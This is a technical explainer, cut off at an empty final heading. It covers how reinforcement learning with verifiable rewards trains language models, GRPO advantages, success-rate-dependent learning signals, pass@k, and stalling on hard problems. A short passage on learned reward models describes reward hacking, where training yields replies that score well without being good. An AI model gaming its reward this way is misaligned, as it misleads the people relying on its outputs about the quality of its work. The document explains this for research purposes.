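# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards for language-model reasoning: how training behaves near the limit of what a model can solve

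## How does a model learn from answers that a program can check?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the right ones more probable. Nobody has to write out a solution for the model to copy. Developers use RLVR late in training, after the model has learned from a very large body of text, and mostly to improve reasoning, meaning the long series of steps a model writes before it answers a mathematics or programming question.

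A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on the prompt and the text written so far. The same model can therefore solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and RLVR depends on that variation. A rollout is one complete attempt, and the verifier is the program that checks it. The model's success rate on a problem, written *p*, is the probability that the verifier marks a single rollout correct. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning begins, whatever other training it has had.

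### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives the settings for R1-Zero, a model that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Each training step ran as follows.

1. Draw 32 problems from the training set.
2. Sample a group of 16 rollouts for each problem, 512 in all, each up to 32,768 tokens long (65,536 later in the run).
3. Run the verifier on every rollout. A correct final answer earns a reward and a wrong one does not. R1-Zero could also earn a reward for putting its reasoning between the required tags.
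4. Compute an advantage for each rollout: how much better its reward is than the average of its group.
5. Update the parameters, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times.

The fifth step needs some mathematics. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces rollout $y$ on problem $x$, and $r$ for the reward, 1 or 0. The average reward is then $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$, which is just *p*. Training should move $\theta$ in the direction that raises it. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, that direction equals the average, over rollouts the model itself produces, of $r \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and an average over rollouts is something one can estimate by sampling. This gives REINFORCE, the policy-gradient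 rule that Ronald Williams published in 1992:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, the gradient is the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and $b$ is a baseline. The verifier affects the update only through the number $r$, so it doesn't need to be differentiable, and any program that returns a number can serve as the verifier.

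A wrong rollout has a reward of zero, so it would have no effect without a baseline. Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the model less likely to produce that rollout again. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows that a baseline that does not depend on the rollout makes individual updates less noisy without changing the expected update.

Algorithms differ largely in where the baseline comes from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard choice for language models, trains a second network to predict the reward, and that network is typically about as large as the model itself. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without it and uses the other attempts at the same problem. For rollout $i$ in a group of $G$:

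$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a group has eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two correct rollouts together carry as much weight as the six wrong ones, with opposite sign. If all eight had failed or all eight had succeeded, every advantage would have been zero and the problem would have contributed nothing to the step.

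GRPO also limits how much the model can change. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 rollouts at once and split them into 16 batches, so by the later batches the model had already changed from the version that generated the rollouts. GRPO corrects for this by weighting each token's term in the objective by the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the earlier version. It also clips that ratio, so that once an update has moved a probability far enough in the intended direction, the term stops pushing it further. The original version of GRPO also penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, but Lambert reports that many recipes for reasoning now switch this penalty off.

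### What a program can check

In mathematics, the verifier usually compares the model's final answer with the known answer. The prompt asks for the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so that the verifier can extract it. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to find the sum of all primes below 20. The reward is 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise, regardless of the working above it.

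Many different programs can solve the same problem, so the verifier runs the code on test inputs. For example, a function for Fibonacci numbers must return 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1 and 55 for input 10. Usually the code must pass every test, though some developers give credit for the fraction it passes. The check is stricter for a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, because the proof checker examines every inference and not only the conclusion. Kyars, in *What is RLVR?*, also lists tools and agent environments (software settings in which a model takes actions and a program can inspect the outcome). A program can also check whether a response follows some instructions about form. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, added constraints to ordinary requests and wrote a checking function for each type of constraint.

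The method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". Lambert, who worked on *Tülu 3*, points out that "verifiable" is a broader term, because code can pass unit tests even if nobody has written down that solution in advance.

Many useful tasks have no such check. For example, a good explanation of opportunity cost has to be clear and complete, which a string comparison can't measure. Developers who want one model to do both kinds of task combine rewards from verifiers with rewards from other sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a training set of roughly 100,000 prompts across mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with verifiers for some rewards and a language model as judge for others. Even when an answer can be checked, a verifier can reject a right answer or accept one that the model reached by bad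 reasoning.

### How it differs from imitation and from learned rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a finished solution and raises the probability of each token in it. This signal is dense, with a target at every position, and it works even on a problem the model would never have solved alone. However, someone has to supply the solutions, and the model learns their author's approach. DeepSeek left SFT out of R1-Zero on the hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning might restrict what the model would try. R1-Zero's success shows that a strong enough base model doesn't need a separate imitation stage, but not that imitation does harm. DeepSeek used some imitation again in R1-Zero's successor, R1. Because R1-Zero's text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the company began R1's training with thousands of examples of more readable reasoning.

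RLVR can also get new training material from a problem it has already used, because the model writes new rollouts on each pass, whereas a second pass in SFT shows it the same text again. Lambert describes hundreds or thousands of passes over a small set of problems, compared with one or two for ordinary instruction tuning. The number varies widely in practice, with about 13 passes in some of the *Tülu 3* experiments and 1.6 in R1-Zero.

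Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an older method, uses the same training loop with a different source of reward. People compare pairs of replies, a second network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its score replaces $r$. Lambert and colleagues describe RLVR as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the reward model.

A reward model can grade an essay, which a verifier cannot. But its scores are only approximate, and long training against them tends to produce replies that score well without being good, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek gave this as a reason for not using learned reward models to train R1-Zero. It did use preference scores to train R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking. On one benchmark, a set of grade-school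 word problems called GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues also got better results from the verifier's rewards alone than from adding reward-model scores to them.

### Pass@1, pass@k and coverage

Pass@1 is the chance that a single rollout is correct. On one problem it equals *p*, and on a benchmark it is the average of *p* over the problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* rollouts is correct. If the attempts are independent, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$. Four invented problems show how far the two can part:

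| Problem | Pass@1 (*p*) | Pass@8 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

Coverage is the set of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of attempts. This model would probably cover A and B with eight attempts at each problem, and would almost certainly add C with a thousand. A claim about coverage therefore means little without the number of attempts. The zero for D also depends on that number, because a language model gives some probability to every text. D's true success rate is above zero but too small to measure.

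Problem B is at the edge of competence, the range of problems that a model solves sometimes but not reliably. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes this range as problems that are neither already solved nor impossible. Problem C is at the hard end of the range, where about one in twelve groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. If training raised the success rate on B from 0.25 to 0.95, pass@1 would rise a lot, but coverage at a hundred attempts would not change. Reliable success on D would extend coverage.

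Measuring pass@k takes some care as well. Chen and colleagues, who introduced the measure for code in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), warned against putting an observed success rate into the formula above, because the result is too low on average. Their estimator uses $n$ rollouts, of which $c$ are correct:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible selections of $k$ rollouts that contain no success. For the earlier group, with two correct out of eight, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79, whereas the naive formula gives 0.68. According to *Beyond Pass@k* (2026), the estimator assumes independent rollouts and an $n$ that is reasonably large relative to $k$. Eight rollouts would give only a rough measurement of pass@4.

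### Where the method came from

Lambert remarks that updating a model according to whether its answer was right is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning. Several groups had applied this idea to language models before it had its present name. In 2022, the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) trained a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning reached the known answer. VinePPO later used PPO with right-or-wrong rewards on mathematics problems.

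*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO in February 2024. It used a learned reward model, rather than a program that checks answers, to score 64 rollouts per question. Training on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

*Tülu 3* introduced the name RLVR that November. It applied the method with PPO as a final stage after SFT and preference training, using about 30,000 prompts, and the effects were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. The 70-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score, already 93.5%, did not change.

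In January 2025, a few months after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, *DeepSeek-R1* combined the two pieces, with much stronger results than before. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, R1-Zero's pass@1 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses also grew much longer, although the reward had no term for length. Reinforcement learning is standard in the 2026 models covered by *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026), and several developers now use it to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics and code before merging them into one model. Most controlled experiments on how RLVR behaves are much smaller in scale, using open models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters or tiny models on synthetic tasks.

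### One reward for thousands of tokens

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a model carries out nineteen steps of a calculation correctly but drops a minus sign in the twentieth, the answer is wrong, the advantage is negative, and the update makes all twenty steps less probable. If the model's working is confused but it guesses the right answer, the update makes both the confused working and the answer more probable.

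Some of this cancels out across a group. In the group with two successes out of eight, a step that occurs in both correct rollouts and one wrong one receives a net push of about 2 × 1.73 − 0.58 = +2.9, while a mistake that occurs in three wrong rollouts receives −1.7. Over many groups, the steps that tend to lead to right answers should gain. But this requires groups that contain both successes and failures, and a long solution can go wrong in many places. *DeepSeekMath* suggested that a reward at the end of each output may be insufficient for complex problems, and tried scoring each reasoning step as well. DeepSeek did not score individual steps when it later trained R1-Zero, whose rollouts could run to tens of thousands of tokens before their one check for correctness.

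Huang and colleagues call it a mystery that a reward based only on the final answer can work over long chains of reasoning. The number of possible rollouts grows exponentially with the number of steps, very few of them end in the right answer, and the reward doesn't indicate which step was wrong.

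## How does the learning signal depend on the success rate?

A problem changes the model's parameters less as the model's success rate on it approaches 0 or 1. The extreme case is a group of answers that are all right or all wrong, where every advantage is zero. The general rule follows from the policy gradient in a few lines of algebra.

### Deriving p(1 − p)

Take a single problem $x$, and write $s(y) = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the direction in parameter space that makes rollout $y$ more probable. Let $g^+$ be the average of $s$ over the model's correct rollouts and $g^-$ the average over its wrong ones. The gradient of the success rate is the average of $r\,s$ over all rollouts. Wrong rollouts have $r = 0$, and a fraction $p$ of rollouts are correct, so

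$$\nabla p = p\,g^+$$

The probabilities of all possible rollouts sum to 1 whatever the parameters are, so a model can only make some rollouts more probable by making others less so. It follows that the average of $s$ over all rollouts is zero:

$$p\,g^+ + (1-p)\,g^- = 0$$

Now split $p\,g^+$ into $(1-p)\,p\,g^+$ and $p \cdot p\,g^+$. In the second part, replace $p\,g^+$ with $-(1-p)\,g^-$, which the zero average allows. The result is

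$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

The bracketed term is the average update direction of correct rollouts minus that of wrong ones, and it differs from problem to problem. The factor in front is the variance of a reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it depends only on $p$.

The factor is small at $p = 0.01$ because correct rollouts are rare and wrong ones have small advantages. With the mean reward as baseline, a correct rollout has an advantage of 0.99, but only 1% of rollouts are correct. The other 99% each have an advantage of −0.01. Multiplying the size of the advantage by its frequency gives 0.0099 for both groups. At $p = 0.99$ the pattern is reversed, and the rare wrong rollouts each have an advantage of −0.99.

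GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that a correct rollout's advantage then becomes $(1-p)/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, a wrong one's becomes $-p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the factor in front of the bracket becomes $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. If each token's gradient has norm at most $B$ and each rollout has at most $T$ tokens, the norm of the whole gradient is at most $2BT\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

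This is only an upper limit, so the gradient must be weak near $p = 0$ and $p = 1$ but isn't necessarily strong at $p = 0.5$, because the bracket may be small. Mahrooghi and colleagues give the same caveat and present the analysis as a simplified intuition.

### Averages and finite groups

Both factors describe an average over unlimited rollouts, but a real training step uses a small group. All $G$ rollouts in a group receive the same reward with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. The table compares the two factors with what happens in groups of eight.

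| Success rate *p* | $p(1-p)$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Chance of a mixed group, *G* = 8 | GRPO's average factor, *G* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 99% | 0.46 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 57% | 0.21 |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 8% | 0.026 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.032 | 0.8% | 0.0026 |

In small groups, GRPO's division by the standard deviation favors hard problems much less than the square root of the plain factor suggests. Between $p = 0.5$ and $p = 0.001$, the plain factor falls 250-fold and its square root 16-fold, while GRPO's factor, averaged over groups of eight, falls about 175-fold. This is because GRPO divides by the standard deviation it observes in each group, so each group's factor equals that observed value, which is zero when all the rewards agree.

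This is because a mixed group almost always contains exactly one success when successes are rare. In a group of 8, its standard deviation is then 0.33 whether $p$ is 0.01 or 0.001, so GRPO scales the update up by the same amount. The square-root factor describes the scaling well only when groups are large enough to contain a success most of the time. When successes are rare, the chance of a mixed group grows roughly in proportion to group size. At $p = 0.01$, it is 8% with 8 rollouts and 15% with the 16 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

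A hard problem therefore affects only a few steps, but its effect on those is large. In a group with one success in eight, the successful rollout has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the update depends heavily on what that one rollout happened to contain. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) points out that when every rollout in a group fails, only the penalty for drifting from the reference copy still moves the model, if the recipe includes one.

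Some mixed groups evidently contribute much more to learning than others, so training need not improve in step with their share. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on mathematics, using a predictor to choose problems with an expected success rate near one half. At their standard learning rate, this raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but accuracy rose in only some settings, and not in those where the share rose most.

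### The gradient gap and the size of a step

Suk and Duan (2025), in *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, call the bracket $g^+ - g^-$ the gradient gap. It equals the gradient of the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because the derivative of the log-odds with respect to $p$ is $1/(p(1-p))$, which cancels the factor $p(1-p)$ in the identity. The log-odds are 0 at $p = 0.5$, −2.2 at 0.1, −4.6 at 0.01 and −6.9 at 0.001.

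A small step of length $\eta$ raises the log-odds by about $\eta$ times the component of the gap in the step's direction. When the log-odds rise steadily, the success rate follows an S-curve, because the same gain in log-odds that takes one problem's success rate from 0.001 to 0.01 takes another's from 0.5 to about 0.91.

The approximation's error grows with $\eta^2$, so the length of the step matters as well as its direction. Suk and Duan prove that the success rate climbs toward 1 if the steps are small enough relative to the gap and their combined progress grows without limit. They also construct a case in which every update points the right way, but the steps are so long that the success rate falls at every step, toward zero.

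The failure comes from the spread among wrong rollouts. An update can make wrong rollouts less probable on average but still make a few of them more probable. Because probabilities respond exponentially to the update, a large step can raise those few more than it raises the correct rollouts. The risk is greater when wrong rollouts vary more than correct ones. Suk and Duan consider this typical of language models, since a problem usually has many kinds of wrong answer and few kinds of right answer.

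The paper then repeats the analysis token by token, which brings in rollout length. The safe step is now proportional to the gap times $(1-p)$, divided by the typical length. GRPO's actual step is proportional to the gap times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, also divided by the length. Both steps scale the same way with length, which may explain why dividing by length makes training more stable.

The ratio of the actual step to the safe one grows with $p$ as $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so it is three times as large at $p = 0.9$ as at $p = 0.5$, and about ten times as large at $p = 0.99$. Suk and Duan suggest that this overshooting is why success can stagnate below 100%. In Dr. GRPO, a variant that divides by neither the standard deviation nor the length, the ratio stays bounded as $p$ approaches 1, but the step is no longer adjusted for long rollouts.

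Evidence for the theory from language models is limited. Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO once on each of three sets of mathematics problems, and in each run accuracy roughly followed the expected curve as the accumulated gap grew. However, they estimated the gap from the GRPO gradient by assuming the square-root factor, so the agreement is a consistency check rather than an independent test. The three runs also cannot show where the threshold lies or whether a real model collapses above it.

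### From one iteration to the next

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies where GRPO would end up if each iteration solved its optimization problem exactly. The objective for an iteration is the average advantage, computed from the previous iteration's model, minus $\beta$ times a penalty for moving away from the reference model. Mroueh shows that this objective contrasts correct rollouts with wrong ones, using weights that depend on the current success rate.

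The best possible model for such an objective has a known form. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each rollout by $\exp(A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the rollout's advantage, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by $1/\sqrt{p_n(1-p_n)}$, where $p_n$ is the success rate at iteration $n$. In its simplest form, the rule for the next iteration is therefore

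$$\log\frac{p_{n+1}}{1-p_{n+1}} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_n(1-p_n)}}$$

The last term is always positive, so the success rate ends up higher than the reference model's. Mroueh proves that under mild assumptions the success rate converges to a fixed value, and that it stays close to that value if the errors from sampling and imperfect optimization are small. For example, if the reference model succeeds 20% of the time and $\beta = 1$, successive iterations give success rates of 75%, 72% and 70%, settling at 68%. A weaker penalty moves the final value closer to 100%.

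Taken literally, the rule favors the hardest problems most. At $p = 0.001$ and $\beta = 1$, a single iteration adds 31.6 to the log-odds, which would make success almost certain. Real runs don't behave this way because the rule assumes an average over every possible rollout, while at that success rate fewer than 1% of groups of eight rollouts would contain a success. The result is therefore best read as describing how GRPO amplifies successes that sampling has already found. Because the rule multiplies the odds, a success rate of exactly zero would stay at zero.

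### Choosing which success rates to favor

GRPO and plain policy gradients put the most weight on problems near $p = 0.5$, but nothing forces a developer to do so. The preference comes from the choice of what to maximize. If training maximizes the average of some function $\phi(p)$ instead of $p$ itself, the chain rule gives each problem the gradient

$$\phi'(p)\,p(1-p)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

and the developer can put the peak almost anywhere by choosing $\phi$. Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, use this to compare about twenty methods. The table shows five objectives, with the weight each gives to the gradient gap when rollouts are unlimited.

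| Method | What it maximizes | Weight on the gap | Peak | Weight at *p* = 0.01 relative to *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| GRPO | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Power, α = 2 | half of pass@2 | $p(1-p)^2$ | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| Pass@8 | $1-(1-p)^8$ | $8p(1-p)^8$ | 0.11 | 4.7 |
| MaxRL | $\log p$ | $1-p$ | toward 0 | 2.0 |

The weight that a pass@k objective gives a problem peaks at $p = 1/(k+1)$. It becomes small once $p$ is well above $1/k$, because raising $p$ further adds almost nothing to pass@k. With $k = 8$, a problem that the model solves half the time has a weight of only 0.016, compared with 0.34 for one it solves a tenth of the time.

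MaxRL maximizes the logarithm of the success rate, so going from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the objective as much as going from 0.4 to 0.8. In practice, group size limits this too. Decugis and colleagues show that with groups of size $G$, MaxRL maximizes the sum of pass@k divided by $k$, for $k$ below $G$. For groups of eight, the weight at $p = 0.01$ is therefore about 0.07, rather than the 0.99 the logarithm would give, and is 14% of the weight at $p = 0.5$. Reweighting can increase the effect of a rare success, but it has no effect on a group without one.

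Decugis and colleagues tested several of these weights on larger models than most studies in this area use. In one experiment, they trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software bugs and evaluated it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real issues from software projects, where tests check each fix. They measured how the share of unsolved problems shrinks as the number of attempts $k$ grows. This share roughly follows $k^{-b}$, so a larger $b$ means extra attempts are more useful. The base model had $b = 0.39$. Training with Dr. GRPO lowered it to 0.34, whereas MaxRL gave 0.37 and the power weight with α = 2 kept it at 0.39. Each doubling of attempts reduces the number of unsolved problems by 24% at 0.39 and 21% at 0.34.

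The difference is modest, and Dr. GRPO also gave the largest improvement shared by all problems. The weight $p(1-p)$ accounts for the flattening. Decugis and colleagues compared each problem's log-odds before and after a stretch of training and fitted a straight line. A slope of 1 means that easy and hard problems gained equally, and a slope above 1 means that easier ones gained more. For Dr. GRPO, the fitted slope was 1.23. The slope calculated from the weight and the problems' success rates, with no free parameters, was 1.19. Most of the problems had success rates below 0.5, so the easier ones were closer to the weight's peak at 0.5 and the model improved faster on them.

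On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, the weights with the best pass@100 peaked at success rates between 0.25 and 0.4, so moving the peak as low as possible was not best either. Decugis and colleagues attribute this to noise, because the signal from very hard problems comes from only a few successes, and some of the problems that remain unsolved late in training are faulty or beyond what the model can solve. Their method, FADE, moves the peak during training to match the model's average success rate. On LiveCodeBench, it did better than the best fixed weights at every $k$ they plotted.

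FADE also adjusts the balance between making correct rollouts more likely and making wrong ones less likely, which is separate from the choice of problems. Giving more weight to successes reduced entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, and giving more weight to failures raised it. FADE starts with the two in balance and adds weight to failures only when entropy falls below a target.

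### Does a problem's own gain follow the formula?

The identity describes how much a problem contributes to an update, but not how much the model then improves on that problem, because every other problem in the batch changes the same parameters. In the software experiment, Decugis and colleagues found that most of the improvement on a problem came from training on other problems. Pass@1 rose from 0.44 to 0.77 on problems the model had never trained on, and from 0.44 to 0.74 on those it had. When a problem first appeared late in training, the model already did as well on it as on problems it had seen before. These results are compatible with the fitted slope of 1.23 if problems of similar difficulty require similar skills, so that the weight determines how fast the model improves on the whole group.

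Learning does not always transfer this well to other problems. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems. Its success rate on those problems rose from 0.10 to 0.28, but it did not improve on the 293 other hard problems or on a held-out set. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and problem difficulty, so we can't tell from them which of these determines how well learning transfers.

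Yang also measured the gain on individual problems directly, while training on a larger set of physics problems with GSPO, a close relative of GRPO. He recorded how many of eight attempts at a problem succeeded and how much the success rate had risen the next time the problem came up. The rate rose by 0.16 to 0.18 for problems solved one to six times in eight, but by only 0.05 and 0.02 at the two ends of the range.

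Yang describes this as a $p(1-p)$ shape, which fits the measured gains at the ends but not in the middle, where they are almost flat. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 2.3 times as large at four successes in eight as at one. The expected gain from a problem's own gradient should differ even more, because the factor affects both the size of the update and how much the success rate responds to it. With GRPO, which uses the factor's square root in the update, the expected gain is about 3.5 times as large at four successes as at one, if the gap is the same size.

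Several things could flatten the curve. Eight attempts give a noisy estimate of $p$, and a problem with a low score by chance on one visit will tend to score higher on the next without any learning. The model was also learning to finish within its limit of about 12,000 tokens, which helps on problems of every difficulty. The data support a weak signal at both extremes, but they aren't enough to distinguish $p(1-p)$ from its square root, or from any other curve that is low at the ends and broad in between.

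## Why does training stall on problems the model rarely solves?

Training can stall on a hard problem because the model never samples a correct solution, because the methods meant to help it find one fail, or because it finds correct solutions but learns little from them. The reward curve is flat in all three cases. The training experiments this section draws on used models of at most 7 billion parameters, some far smaller.

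### No rollout succeeds

Mistakes compound over a long solution. Suppose each step is independently right with probability $q$ and the model never corrects a mistake. A solution of $T$ steps is then right with probability $q^T$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this rule to relate single-step accuracy to the length of task a model can complete. Over 50 steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 0.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a model with 99% accuracy per step. The table also shows the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one success.

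| Steps | Success at 90% per step | Groups of 8 with a success | Success at 99% per step | Groups of 8 with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34.9% | 97% | 90.4% | 100% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4% | 60.5% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 36.6% | 97% |

Real models follow the rule only loosely, since their accuracy changes over the course of a task and they sometimes repair their own mistakes. They can also do worse than the rule predicts. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports on ten models acting as agents, including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that completed 76% of short tasks. The rule predicts that it would complete 33% of tasks about four times as long, but it completed only 22%, likely because agents tend to persist with a wrong guess. However, three of the ten models completed at least 79% of the longest tasks.

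When every rollout in a group fails, GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero, so it treats a rollout that went wrong in its last line the same as one that was nonsense throughout. If training also penalizes moving away from the reference model, that penalty still applies, and Agrawal and colleagues warn that it can undo earlier learning on hard problems. Ding (2026), in *LoRA Scaffolded Policy Optimization (LSPO)*, calls problems where every rollout fails "cliff" problems and notes that the model can improve on them only indirectly, when training on other problems changes shared parameters.

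In *VeriGate*, Agrawal and colleagues measured how common such problems are. They trained two Qwen2.5-Instruct models with GRPO on MATH and the harder DAPO-MATH, and counted the problems on which every sampled rollout failed.

| Model size | Training set | Before training | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| 1.5 billion | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
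| 7 billion | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| 7 billion | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

The shares barely fell, but they probably overstate what the models cannot do. The main runs used only eight rollouts per problem and cut responses off at 512 tokens for the smaller model and 2,048 for the larger one, so some rollouts may have failed because they ran out of tokens. The share for the 7-billion-parameter model is also hard to reconcile with its score of 62% on a MATH test set after training. Both figures can be right only if the model solves nearly every problem either always or never.

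In *Unlocking the Unsolvable*, Zhu and Han (2026) sampled 64 attempts from Qwen3-1.7B on each of 2,000 competition problems. The model failed every attempt on 147 of them, or 7%. They then trained it on the full set for 1,200 steps and tracked those 147 problems. The model's average chance of solving one at least once in eight attempts rose from 2% to about 24% in the first 400 steps, then leveled off. At the end of training, it still failed all eight attempts on more than three quarters of the 147.

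The initial 2% means the success rates were not exactly zero. It corresponds to about 0.3% per attempt, and at that rate the model fails a problem 64 times in a row more than 80% of the time.

Whether such rare successes are enough depends on how many groups contain one. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this on tiny models (1.3 to 85 million parameters) trained from scratch on a text game. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but after two failures the better move is to switch to another tool. They controlled how often the training text showed that switch, and so how often the base model would try it. Before running GRPO, they calculated how many groups should contain at least one rollout that switched and won.

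Runs had an even chance of learning to switch when the expected number of groups containing a success was about 35. The chance was about one in ten at 10 groups and nine in ten at 80. When only one in 232 decisions in the text showed the switch, no run learned it with the standard amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much. The number of groups with a success mattered more than the number of attempts. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs succeeded using groups of four and one of ten using groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little.

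A run with too few successes ended up worse than it began. The key usually worked and kept earning rewards, so training cut the base model's small probability of choosing the switch by a quarter to a half.

The threshold of 35 is specific to this game and training recipe. If it also applied to a model that gets each solution step right 90% of the time, the model would need about 860 groups of eight for 50-step solutions and about 165,000 for 100-step solutions.

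### Exploration aids can fail too

One response to stalled training is to change the algorithm so that the model tries more varied solutions or gets credit for partial progress. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several such methods on a search problem. The prompt lists the connections in a graph where ten branches, each ten nodes long, lead out from a center. The model has to write the path from the center to a given end node. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which got no reward on this task.

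Dr. GRPO had no training signal, as expected. The other three methods also failed, even though they use more than a reward for the final answer.

- VinePPO scores each step by how much it changes the chance of success, which it estimates by running new rollouts from before and after the step. None of those rollouts succeeded, so every score was zero.
- Progress rewards use a second model to make that estimate. Prakash and Buvanesh supplied models that solved the task about 65% and 85% of the time, and half or more of the steps then received a nonzero score. The model in training still degenerated into repeating words or characters, perhaps because the second model's abilities were too different from its own.
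- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards getting at least one right answer in N attempts, which should encourage variety. It puts very large weights on wrong answers when failure is almost certain. On a smaller graph that Dr. GRPO could solve, this made the output degenerate too, and a stronger penalty for leaving the reference model kept training stable without any learning.

All four methods worked on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model initially succeeded about 20% of the time. Prakash and Buvanesh had to write their own versions of several methods, but this result makes a basic coding error unlikely.

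Changing the training data worked. Plain Dr. GRPO learned the ten-branch task when graphs with five branches of five nodes made up half of the training set. Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model learned to explore only two branches before answering. With five branches of two nodes, it learned to look the answer up in the list and never backtrack. In both cases the average training reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. Training on all these kinds of graph together also worked, so a developer doesn't have to know in advance which ones will help.

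Most of the skill came from the easier graphs. The second model with 65% success had trained only on five branches of five nodes, and the one with 85% had trained on those and the ten-branch graphs together. Training on the easier graphs was enough to raise success on the hard task well above the level where every rollout fails. But this result comes from one small model on a task whose smaller versions need exactly the same procedure, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open whether the same would happen with mathematics or code.

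On other hard reasoning problems, *POPE* (2026) reports that long training eventually produced some reward on only about 6% of them. Standard exploration methods, such as an entropy bonus, made similarly few problems solvable, and entropy grew out of control. Compounding errors may explain this result. Choosing tokens more randomly may turn up a new idea, but it also makes every routine step less reliable. If accuracy per step drops from 99% to 98%, success over 50 steps drops from 60% to 36%.

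### Correct rollouts that teach little

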